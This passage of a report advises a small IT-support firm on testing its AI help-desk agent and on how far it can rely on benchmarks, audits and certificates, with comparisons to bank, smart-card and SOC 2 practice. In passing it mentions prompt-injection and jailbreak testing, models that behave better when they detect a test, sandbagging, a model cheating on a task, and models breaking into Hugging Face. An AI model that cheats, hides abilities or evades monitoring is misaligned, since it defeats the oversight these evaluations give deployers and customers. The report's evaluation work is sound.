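| Friday | AILuminate's public sample of 1,200 prompts, then reading the week's failures | $110 |

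Including 40 hours of her time, the week costs about $4,000. If she has only two days, she should keep Monday and Thursday, because those tests concern the firm's own tickets and the harms it has chosen to test for. Wednesday's prompts look like an attack, so she should send them from a separate account. Once everything is connected, rerunning the set after a model update should take about a day.

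None of this replaces the 100 agent tasks. She tests the whole product only on Monday, and 20 tickets without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. She gets a quick search for obvious weaknesses and a set of logs to compare with next month's.

### Why some dangerous-capability tests stay private

Public test suites are weakest at measuring the most dangerous abilities. A hard question about making a virus can reveal hazardous information, and a good answer key reveals more. The Virology Capabilities Test therefore doesn't publish its questions openly. WMDP, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, leaves out the most sensitive material and asks about related knowledge instead. A high score on WMDP is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a model could help build a weapon.

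Test makers also withhold questions because published ones end up in training data. If a model has memorised the answer to a hacking puzzle, it looks more capable than it is, and a deployer who believes the score will be too cautious. A leaked list of harmful requests is worse, because a developer can train a model to refuse those exact requests, which makes it look safer than it is. The support firm can still use an old public attack list to find failures, but should give little weight to a clean result on one.

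Hidden tests are the usual remedy. In July, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) launched a programme called AITE, which tests models on data that NIST never releases. Anyone who accepts the rules can apply to supply a dataset or a model. NIST publishes each model's score with the metric and a measure of uncertainty. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so the programme doesn't yet measure any dangerous capability.

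The support firm could offer NIST a set of disguised tickets. If NIST accepts them, the firm would learn how the leading models handle the tickets without running the test itself. The firm may have to wait, because NIST is taking very few datasets at first. NIST also warns that results on its tasks may not carry over to new tasks.

A tester who uses an ordinary API has to send her private prompts to the provider's computers. NIST is working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on tests that protect both sides' secrets. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets an outsider write code against dummy data and submit it to the owner of the real data, who reviews it, runs it and releases only the agreed result. This could let a developer keep its weights private while a test maker keeps its questions private. So far the collaboration supports NIST's own research, and a small deployer can't sign up for it as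 a service.

### What a second firm needs to rely on a score

Suppose another company sells a human-resources agent built on Fable 5.2 and asks the support firm for its test results. A confirmed successful attack is the easiest result to reuse. If the support firm shares a ticket that made Fable 5.2 write a working exploit, the second company can run the same ticket and check what happens. A result of no successful attacks is much harder to reuse, because it depends on everything about the test and the product.

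| What the first firm should record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The model requested, the model that answered, and the date | The score may belong to a fallback model or an old version |
| Effort setting, token limit and attempts per task | A low score may only reflect a small budget |
| The provider's filters and the customer's access level | A verified tester's results may differ from an ordinary customer's |
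| The product's instructions, tools and permissions | A failure of the first product may look like a failure of the model |
| The version of the test and whether it is public | Nobody can judge whether the model had seen the questions |
| The grader and how often it errs | Two graders may turn the same answers into different scores |
| The number of failures and of tests, with the answers if possible | "0%" could mean none of 20 or none of 20,000 |

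Inspect's log files store much of this, including the settings, token counts, software versions and full transcripts. They can't record the provider's hidden filters, and the firm has to add a record of its own permissions. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition of researchers, defines a common file format so that scores from different tools and papers can go into one database. The format makes a missing token limit easy to spot but doesn't help recover it.

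Testers who share a format can also reach different results. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, companies that had taken part in Singapore's testing pilot asked for standards under which two testers would reach the same outcome on the same system, which they don't yet have. Resaro, a testing company, promotes a method called ASQI that scores a product on a five-level scale for each quality that matters in its use. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes the method as repeatable and readable by managers without technical training. That readability helps customers, but the second company would still need the counts behind each level.

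### Singapore's pilot paired deployers with testers

Critics of shared tests say generic questions miss what goes wrong in a real product. Singapore's AI safety institute largely agrees and would use standard benchmarks only as a starting point.

Singapore has tried sharing testers instead. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 companies and public bodies that had deployed AI applications. The pilot began in February 2025. The applications included an airport chatbot, a hospital's summaries of medical reports and a bank's email generator. Twelve of the applications served internal users, and 12 had a person checking the output.

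The deployers' choices support the critics. Testers used standard benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications, mainly to check for things like toxic content. They preferred data made for the application, simulated edge cases, and deliberate attacks. Deployers cared most about accuracy, which came up in 15 applications, compared with three for security.

| Measure | What the pilot found |
|---|---|
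| Effort | Often 50–100 hours in total for deployer and tester, over two to four weeks; a few needed hundreds |
| Size of test | Usually a few hundred cases; two testers ran tens or hundreds of thousands |
| Grading | 14 testers used a model as a judge; people reviewed results in 13 cases |
| Most common obstacle | Finding or generating suitable test data (13 cases) |
| Other obstacles | API access or speed (5), confidentiality (5), poor logs of intermediate steps (4), access to experts (4), results that didn't repeat (3) |

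At the support firm's rate of $75 an hour, 50 to 100 hours would cost $3,750–$7,500, although a specialist would probably charge more. That is much less than the firm's own $33,000 test, but it pays for a smaller test.

The most useful lesson for testing agents is to check their intermediate steps. At Changi General Hospital, the testing firm Softserve added two checks to the obvious one of comparing the application's final recommendation with a doctor's. It compared the facts the model had extracted from each report with the correct facts, then put those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see which recommendation should follow. When the final recommendation was wrong, the hospital could see whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guideline. Both added checks ran as ordinary scripts, so they didn't depend on a second model's judgement.

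Another tester, Advai, used its knowledge of how work passed between the steps of a fact-checking service to improve its attacks. The support firm could give a tester its logs and a diagram of the agent for the same purpose.

However, the pilot offers weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. Only three applications used a model to direct an agent's work, and the foundation deliberately didn't ask for the test results, so it can't say how many products failed, how badly, or whether the deployers fixed them. It did learn how testers work, and other companies can copy those methods, though they can't reuse the scores.

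### The sandbox that followed

In July 2025, the pilot became a standing programme called the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where "sandbox" means a programme for supervised trials. By May 2026, AI Verify Foundation counted 30 tested applications from 14 sectors, a total that appears to include the original 17. The latest group of 13 included a hiring agent, accounting software with autonomous agents, and a chatbot that offers emotional support to children.

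The support firm might qualify. Its application must use a language model or something similar, be live or nearly live, and teach the organisers something new. In July 2025, AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* listed agents and the disclosure of private data as examples of what would count as new. The foundation doesn't charge for introductions and guidance, but the tester may. Some funding is available, and one criterion is that the work is done in Singapore.

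Testing takes up to three months. AI Verify Foundation provides no test environment and says that participation doesn't bring regulatory approval. The deployer and the tester keep the results between themselves, but participants publish a case study of their methods, difficulties and effort. The programme tests applications, not the foundation models underneath them, so it can help the firm find out what its product adds but not what Fable 5.2 can do.

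A small company also has to judge whether a tester is any good. In May 2026, Singapore announced a scheme to accredit testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* gives the third quarter as the expected opening date. Accreditation is free, lasts 12 months, and covers a firm's skills, finances and track record. The foundation warns that accreditation doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe.

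### What public bodies offer small firms elsewhere

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, in which a national authority advises a company while it develops or tests an AI system. Small companies based in the EU get priority and normally pay nothing. The authority then writes a report that the company can use to help show compliance with the Act. The original deadline for opening these sandboxes was August 2026, but the firm should check what its own country offers. It can expect legal guidance more than tests of whether a model can break into computer systems.

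The EU also co-funds facilities where companies can test AI products in realistic conditions, often at a discount. The facilities specialise in health care, manufacturing, farming and food, and cities. A maker of hospital robots could use one, but none is obviously suited to a company that repairs office laptops.

**United Kingdom.** The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives small firms free tools and published research, and does its hands-on testing with the developers of leading models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help those developers agree on good practice that could later become formal standards, and says it doesn't seek to impose requirements. The government has also launched a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, the professional body for computing. Its tasks include a skills framework and a list of the information that outside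 testers need, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*. Deployers could cite that list when they ask a provider for details.

**United States.** CAISI, which tested Fable 5's safeguards in June, has since become CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and tests of abilities that could threaten national security. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Deployers benefit indirectly if those tests lead to better safeguards, but the center doesn't offer to test their products.

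Until 22 February 2027, a small firm can also comment on NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift, and it can use the draft to design its own trials. It can join NIST's AI consortium if it can contribute expertise, data or models. Members must sign a research agreement, which is a large commitment for a firm of eight people that only wants a test result.

### The proposed standards body and its status

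In a July 2026 essay, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led body to test leading models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about creating a standards body to that essay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that on 15 September OpenAI confirmed the work. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would proceed with the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

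Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. A draft White House order for a body with federal oversight had failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves first, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report.

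| Part of the plan | Status in late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Standards for outside tests before release | Planned |
| Rules for reporting safety incidents | Planned |
| Accreditation of auditors | Planned |
| Running tests itself | Undecided; might overlap with CAISSI |
| Which companies it covers | Undecided; Meta and many developers of open models probably not at first |
| Powers of enforcement | Not set out |
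| Chief executive | Several names under discussion |

The companies modeled SAFA on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf, but their plan gives SAFA less power than the comparison suggests. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. SAFA would start without federal supervision, and nobody has said what would happen to a developer that failed a test or declined to take one. Some people in the industry also fear that SAFA's standards would shut out competitors, especially developers of open models.

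Two other proposals would give outsiders closer access. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some consider such testing unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely.

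### Who the testers depend on

All these arrangements except the bill depend on providers' consent. Henry Papadatos, who runs the research group SaferAI, told Axios that the companies' openness is good but "it's only based on their goodwill". Public testers have much the same problem. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) said the gaps in British law include the lack of legal powers to access models and of independent checks on safety claims. Politics can also disrupt a public tester. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the government planned to move three senior CAISSI officials after coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

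Personal ties, as well as money, raise doubts about independence. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider groups like METR too close to the leading developers. One lead investigator of the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face is married to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says the appointment came after the investigation ended. Defenders reply that the field is small and that former employees of AI companies are well placed to judge models. That reasonably explains the ties, but testers still need to disclose them.

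Product testers like those in Singapore depend on the deployer, who chooses them, agrees on what they will test, often pays them, and can keep a bad result private. A tester who finds too many problems may lose the next contract. The support firm can reduce this pressure by fixing the scope and fee in advance and promising to show customers the full report whatever it contains.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside tests need measurement standards, a way to tell affected parties about failures, and a duty to fix those failures, as well as better access. SAFA could supply the standards, and could help deployers a good deal by requiring every result to be reported with the model version, safeguards and token limit. But the published plans wouldn't give a customer like the support firm the right to see those results.

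## How other industries rely on parts they cannot open

A bank that buys a credit-scoring model usually can't read its code. Payment-card makers buy their chips from other companies, and few customers of a cloud service see its data centres. All of these buyers have standard ways to get evidence about the part they didn't make. The support firm wants to know which of these methods would work for Fable 5.2.

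### How banks validate a model they bought

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "model risk", the harm that can follow from wrong or misused models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, adopted it in 2017. Under the text in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a bank should validate its use of a bought model on the same principles as a model it built. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, the work goes roughly like this:

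1. Before buying, the bank gets the vendor's test results, an explanation of the design, and a statement of the model's assumptions and limitations. It checks whether the vendor used data about borrowers like its own.
2. It changes inputs slightly and watches the output, which is called sensitivity analysis. If an extra $100 of income doubles an applicant's predicted risk, the model is unstable.
3. It compares the model's predictions with those of another model and investigates large differences.
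4. Once the loans have run for a while, it compares the predictions with what borrowers did (outcomes analysis).
5. It keeps monitoring the model, and reviews it at least once a year.
6. It prepares a fallback in case the vendor stops supplying the model.

Banks may have to rely more on steps 2 and 3 when the vendor hides the code. Step 4 gives the firmest evidence. If the model predicts that 3% of 1,000 borrowers will default, the bank should see about 30 defaults. If that prediction is accurate and borrowers default independently, the count would fall between about 19 and 41 in 95% of cases, so 50 defaults would need an explanation.

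The support firm can copy most of this procedure. It can change the sender's job title in a ticket and see whether the agent's command changes, send the same tickets to a second model, and keep that model ready as a fallback. It can also use outcomes analysis for accidents, because its logs record every botched repair. Outcomes analysis doesn't work for intrusions, because the firm may never see an intruder use its agent, whereas a bank sees defaults every month. A year without an intruder would be weak evidence of what the agent could do for a skilled attacker.

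Regulators also wanted someone to argue with the model's builders. In its 2011 letter, the Federal Reserve called this "effective challenge" and said that it takes incentives, competence and influence. A firm of eight will struggle to provide the right incentives, since the tester's salary depends on selling the agent. A bank that can't do the necessary validation before using a model should compensate with other controls, according to the letter. For the support firm, that would mean taking permissions away from the agent.

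### What replaced the 2011 guidance

The three agencies replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdraws the OCC's 2011 version, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* contains the new text.

| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | No size limit at first; the FDIC later set one of $1 billion in assets | Those with over $30 billion in assets |
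| Advice on bought models | Vendor's evidence, sensitivity analysis, comparison with other models, outcomes analysis, monitoring, a fallback plan | Understanding the model, outcomes analysis, monitoring |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it. The agencies left out generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks that use them still have to manage the risk under the general rules, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. In April the agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

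So the best-known American rules for validating a bought model don't cover the kind of model the support firm buys. In November, the OCC partly filled this gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The US government now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots and agents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements for banks. Examiners may still draw on the older principles for managing model risk, adapted to systems that give varying answers and that an outside company keeps updating.

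The framework's approach to risk suits the support firm. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the possible consequences of failure, how much it is allowed to do on its own, and how closely people oversee it. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

If the firm sells its agent to a bank, it should expect questions like these. State-supervised banks could ask them too. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

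### How a card maker reuses a chip's certificate

Smart-card makers have a stricter system, because outside laboratories open the chip. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A laboratory checks a product against its "security target", a document that states what the product protects, against which threats and under which assumptions. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

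A bank card combines a chip from one company with software from another. In a composite evaluation, one laboratory evaluates the chip and another evaluates the finished card, reusing the first laboratory's results. This saves card makers from each paying to have the same chip evaluated again. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2018) specifies what information each party receives.

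| What the chip side provides | Card's software developer | Card's evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Certification report | Yes | Yes |
| Security target and user guidance | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential report on the chip's design and the attacks tried on it | No | Yes |
| Chip samples that accept the evaluator's own test software | No | On request |

The confidential report lets the second laboratory build on the first one's attacks without revealing the chip's weak points to every customer. It identifies the exact chip and configuration, outlines the design, and summarises each kind of attack with its result. The chip maker decides who receives it and shares it under a confidentiality agreement.

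The card's evaluator then does the following:

1. Compares the security targets of the chip and the card for contradictions.
2. Verifies that the card contains the certified version of the chip, with the right settings.
3. Checks that the software developer followed the chip's user guidance, or justified each departure from it.
4. Tests the functions of the finished card, without repeating the chip's own functional tests.
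5. Looks for weaknesses in the combination and attacks the finished card.

Step 3 matters because a chip's security can depend on the software using it correctly. *ETR for composite evaluation* (2024), by the European certification group SOG-IS, is a template for the confidential report. One of its sample entries describes a cryptographic processor with no defences of its own against two common kinds of physical attack. The laboratory tested the processor's resistance together with optional software libraries, so a card maker that wrote its own library couldn't rely on the result.

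The evidence also expires. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), the card's evaluator has to submit the results of its attacks within 18 months of the chip report. If the card also reuses a report on its operating system, the 18 months run from the oldest report in the chain. For example, a chip report from January 2026 and an operating system report from October 2026 give a deadline of July 2027. A major advance in attack methods can force an earlier reassessment of the chip. A card evaluator who finds a flaw in the chip also has to tell the chip's certification body.

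Certifying the chip and the software separately doesn't certify the two combined, so the evaluator still has to do the composite work. The Common Criteria offer another method, which mainly examines how two certified products interact, but it covers only fairly weak attackers and so doesn't suit bank cards.

### How to read a SOC 2 report

Cloud customers get evidence that is less technical, such as a SOC 2 report. This is an accounting firm's opinion on whether a service company's controls meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the service company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the correct processing of data.

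Suppose the support firm stores its tickets with a hosting company and asks for the company's report. The firm can conclude little from a favourable opinion on the first pages until it has checked five things.

| What to check | What it means | How it could mislead the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The services and criteria the auditor examined | The report covers file storage, but the firm uses a newer database service |
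| Period | A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date; a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over some months, often six to 12 | A report for the year to June has no evidence about December |
| Exceptions | Cases in which a control failed the auditor's test | Two of 25 departed employees still had working accounts, yet the overall opinion was favourable |
| Subcontractors | The company may leave their controls out (the "carve-out" method) | Another company runs the data centre, so the firm needs that company's report too |
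| Customer's controls | Things that customers must do for the company's controls to achieve their purpose | The firm never removes its own former employees' accounts |

The last row is easy to overlook. The hosting company may restrict access perfectly, but it can't know that one of the eight has left the support firm. If nobody closes her account, she can still read customers' tickets, even though the auditor's conclusion remains correct.

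Auditors often test samples, so the rule of three applies here too. If none of 25 randomly chosen accounts shows a problem, up to 11% of all accounts could still have one. After the period ends, the company may offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but the auditor hasn't checked that claim.

A SOC 2 auditor examines the controls that a company has described. For a company that sells access to a foundation model, these might include limits on who can copy the weights or read customers' prompts. The auditor can find all of these controls satisfactory without assessing what an intruder could do with the model.

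### Five conditions for reusing evidence

These practices suggest five conditions under which a buyer can rely on somebody else's examination:

- The part is fixed, and the buyer can identify it.
- Its maker states the assumptions of use.
- The examiner knows which threats to test for.
- The examiner is competent and has deep access.
- The buyer gets notice of changes.

Smart cards come closest to meeting all five. Foundation models partly meet some of them, and a provider could improve on several without new scientific research.

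A downloadable model clearly meets the first condition. A firm that runs Gemma 4 can hash the weights to show that its copy matches the one somebody else tested. The name "Fable 5.2" is a less precise identifier, because Anthropic can change the filters and serving software behind it.

The model itself also changes too fast for the card industry's timetable. With an 18-month limit, evidence about Fable 5 from June 2026 would stay usable until December 2027, but Anthropic had replaced that model twice by November 2026. Certification bodies can handle a small change to a chip by assessing what it affects. Nobody can reliably do the same for a retrained model, because training can alter many behaviours at once. For example, a buyer couldn't have told from the version numbers that Fable 5.2 would cheat less than Fable 5.1 on peralice's task.

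Providers meet the second condition only partly. Their usage rules list what customers may not do, and their system cards describe the settings of many tests. A chip's user guidance goes further and specifies what the developer's software must do for the chip's protection to hold. Anthropic could provide similar guidance for agents, stating, for instance, that its prompt-injection results assume a person approves every command on another machine. The deploying firm could then check whether its product meets that assumption. That check resembles the lighter duty that Williams and colleagues sketched for deployers.

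The third condition is harder to meet. Laboratories that test smart cards share documents on known attack methods and how to rate their difficulty. AI companies have only begun to agree on a severity scale for jailbreaks, and an attack on a model can be any text. Jailbreaks also spread more easily, because anyone can paste a published one into a ticket, whereas many attacks on a chip require the card itself and laboratory equipment. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better, a problem that chip evaluators don't normally face.

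Some examiners of foundation models do get deep access. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic, though on a question of little relevance to a firm running a help desk. Deployers most lack a way for examiners to pass confidential findings to the deployer's own evaluator. A small company that writes card software never sees the confidential report on the chip, and doesn't need to, because its evaluator does. If Anthropic's outside testers could give a similar report on cyber safeguards to a tester hired by the support firm, the firm would benefit from information too sensitive to share with every customer. The firm would have to pay for a trustworthy tester.

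Notice of change would be the easiest condition to meet. Providers already announce new models and the retirement of old ones. They could also tell customers whenever they change the weights or filters behind an existing model name, without revealing how the new filter works. But providers can't give notice of what they don't know. Anthropic, for example, couldn't have warned anyone about the eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers before it discovered the gap.

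### Why a model is not like a chip

Even if a provider met all five conditions, nobody would have a full specification of what its foundation model does. A chip, by contrast, has a limited set of instructions, and its security target lists the functions that the evaluator must test. The card's own security functions must not rely on anything in the chip outside the certified part.

The support firm can't follow that rule because it can't buy only the tested part of a model. It uses Fable 5.2 to diagnose printers, but the same model can write exploits, and users can reach both abilities through the same ticket form. An evaluator could certify that the model handles 1,000 repairs correctly without establishing whether it can do something dangerous outside those repairs.

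A chip evaluator mostly checks whether the security functions work and whether an attacker can defeat them. Anyone testing a model for dangerous capabilities also has to ask what else it can do, which is an open-ended question. The model's general purpose makes this harder because the provider can't foresee every product, and each product may give the model new things to act on. The Joint Interpretation Library's 2018 method could in principle apply to any secure computer product built on an independently evaluated part, but foundation models lack a security target that covers everything the product exposes.

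The comparison with other industries holds better for narrow claims. An examiner could test whether one version of Anthropic's cyber classifier blocks a specified set of attacks, and report the settings and the date. A deployer with the same version and settings could reuse that result for those attacks. The comparison holds better still for the deployer's own permission system, which a script can test completely.

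The firm is also a vendor, since its customers can't open the agent, just as the firm can't open Fable 5.2. It can use the format of a SOC 2 report for them with little effort, as long as it doesn't call the result an audit. It could state in two pages which version it tested and when, list the failures, and explain that it didn't examine the underlying model. It would also list what each customer has to do for the results to hold, such as reviewing scripts before approving them and closing the accounts of people who leave.

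## What AI certificates and audit reports tell a deployer

A bank considering the support agent asks the firm for its "AI certifications and audit reports". The firm has none of its own, but it can collect several from its suppliers, and more may follow. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for completing the audits.

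Before the firm forwards a certificate or audit report, its tester should find out whether the examiner assessed how a company manages AI or what a model or product does.

| Document | What the examiner looks at | Who examines it, and with what access | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Management: who is responsible for AI, how the company assesses risks, what records it keeps | An accredited certification firm, using internal documents and interviews | What any model can do |
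| Provider's SOC 2 report | Management: controls over security and sometimes privacy or availability | An accounting firm, using records and samples | Whether the model would help an intruder |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Both: how one AI agent behaves under attack, and the company's policies | A testing company attacks the running product, and an auditor reviews the evidence | The underlying model's full ability; changes since the last test |
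| Published third-party assessment of a model | Behaviour or ability, often on one or two questions | A specialist evaluator, often with API access for days or weeks | Other threats, other versions and the deployer's product |

### Certificates for management

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an "AI management system", the policies, roles and reviews through which a company controls its work on AI. Certifiers need accreditation, which in the US comes from a body called ANAB. ANAB granted its first accreditation for this standard in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

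The standard requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems but does not set a pass mark for the models themselves. A provider could in principle record that its model is very good at hacking, document why it accepts the risk, and keep its certificate. The support firm should ask for the certificate's scope and for the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company applies and its reasons for leaving others out.

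A provider's SOC 2 report can help the firm judge whether the provider protects the tickets the agent sends it, which the bank will want to know. KPMG expects upcoming changes to the SOC 2 criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI, but the criteria will still be criteria for controls.

### AIUC-1 and tests of a particular agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, a public entry for a company that sells AI sales coaching, describes the certification as applying to a specific AI system or product. A vendor's certificate for its AI sales assistant is therefore not evidence about its AI help desk.

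According to the assessment firm Schellman, AIUC first helps a company seeking certification fix any gaps in its policies and technology. AIUC then attacks the product, looking for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, harmful output and invented facts. Finally, an auditor such as Schellman reviews the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the audit is annual.

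This comes much closer to answering the support firm's question about what its product adds. Schellman says certification involves thousands of attack scenarios. If an agent passed 3,000 independent scenarios without a failure, the rule of three would put its failure rate on similar attacks below 0.1%. A buyer can't calculate this from the certificate, so she should ask how many scenarios AIUC ran, how many the agent failed and which model it used. Providers replace models so often that, even with quarterly tests, an agent could run for weeks on a model it hadn't been tested with.

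AIUC wrote the standard, helps companies meet it, and runs the tests, which is a weakness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews. She runs Schellman, which sells such audits, and is talking about AI developers in general, but her warning also applies to AIUC. Schellman limits the problem by acting only as an assessor.

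Companies often combine these documents. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, added an AIUC-1 certificate to its ISO 42001 certificate and SOC 2 report. The American accountants' institute behind SOC 2 now offers a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1. Of the three, only AIUC-1 involves attacking the agent, though a buyer who sees all three documents might assume that three examiners tested it.

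### Published assessments of a model

Outside evaluators' reports are the only documents in the table that may measure what the underlying model can do. The Frontier Model Forum says they can be used to confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method, and supply expertise the developer lacks. These reports tend to be narrow. METR's report on Opus 5.5, for example, didn't cover cyberattacks.

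Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the access an evaluator gets shapes its whole method. A deployer should therefore check what access the evaluator had, and the report's date, before reading the conclusion.

### The January 2026 proposal for frontier AI audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a more demanding kind of examination. An auditor would verify a leading developer's safety and security claims using non-public information, and would examine the whole company as well as its models. The report would state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusion. (Charnock and colleagues' levels AL1 to AL3 have similar names but describe an evaluator's access.)

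| Level | Length and estimated cost | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions, with classifiers on or off; the model's reasoning; some internal documents and interviews | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; removal of all safeguards; samples of training and test logs; past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in systems they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
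| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring or hardware itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

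Brundage and colleagues say the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. For a deployer, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements without checking them and are unlikely to catch a model that hides an ability. At AAL-2, they reproduce some of the company's own tests and use access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging.

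An audit can also be right about what it examined and still mislead the reader, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. Three of their four examples apply directly to the support firm:

- An auditor may examine the flagship model and miss a riskier one. A clean report on Fable 5.2 wouldn't cover Opus 4.8, which takes over some of the agent's work after a refusal.
- The provider may change a filter or setting after the audit, even if the weights stay the same.
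- Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm through a series of tool calls.

Their fourth example is a company that protects its public API well but its model weights poorly.

So far, only the lowest level, AAL-1, has much of a track record. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They thought AAL-2 would become feasible in early to mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, the last two only with heavy investment. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 resembled an AAL-2 audit in length and use of interviews, but covered only the acceleration of AI research. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes plans for pilot audits by the new think tank, which doesn't intend to become a regular auditor.

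The six companies' pledge doesn't specify which level they will buy. Desai points out that the September accord behind it doesn't define who may assess a company or what independence requires. A company could keep the pledge by commissioning either three weeks of API tests or a year-long investigation.

### Why the proposal leaves out most deployers

Brundage and colleagues focus on audits of developers and don't cover companies that only deploy or integrate other companies' models. They chose this focus because developers control a model's basic capabilities, and improving the model improves every product built on it. They also argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model.

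It isn't entirely clear who counts as a developer under the proposal. A company does if it significantly extends a model's capabilities, for example by adding major features such as tool use. The support firm gives Fable 5.2 tools, but the model can already use tools and the firm mainly adds passwords and commands, so the proposal probably doesn't cover it. The firm couldn't afford to be covered, since even the cheapest audit would take 30% of $1 million in revenue.

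Starting with developers is reasonable, because a team of eight can't audit Anthropic and has to rely on an auditor. But then no one assesses the dangers that come from the agent's administrator passwords. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits of developers need to be combined with assessments of particular deployments. For the support firm, that means testing its own product, and perhaps getting an AIUC-1 certificate or using a tester from a programme like Singapore's.

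### Who pays the auditor and who chooses the tests

A developer that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one next time. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

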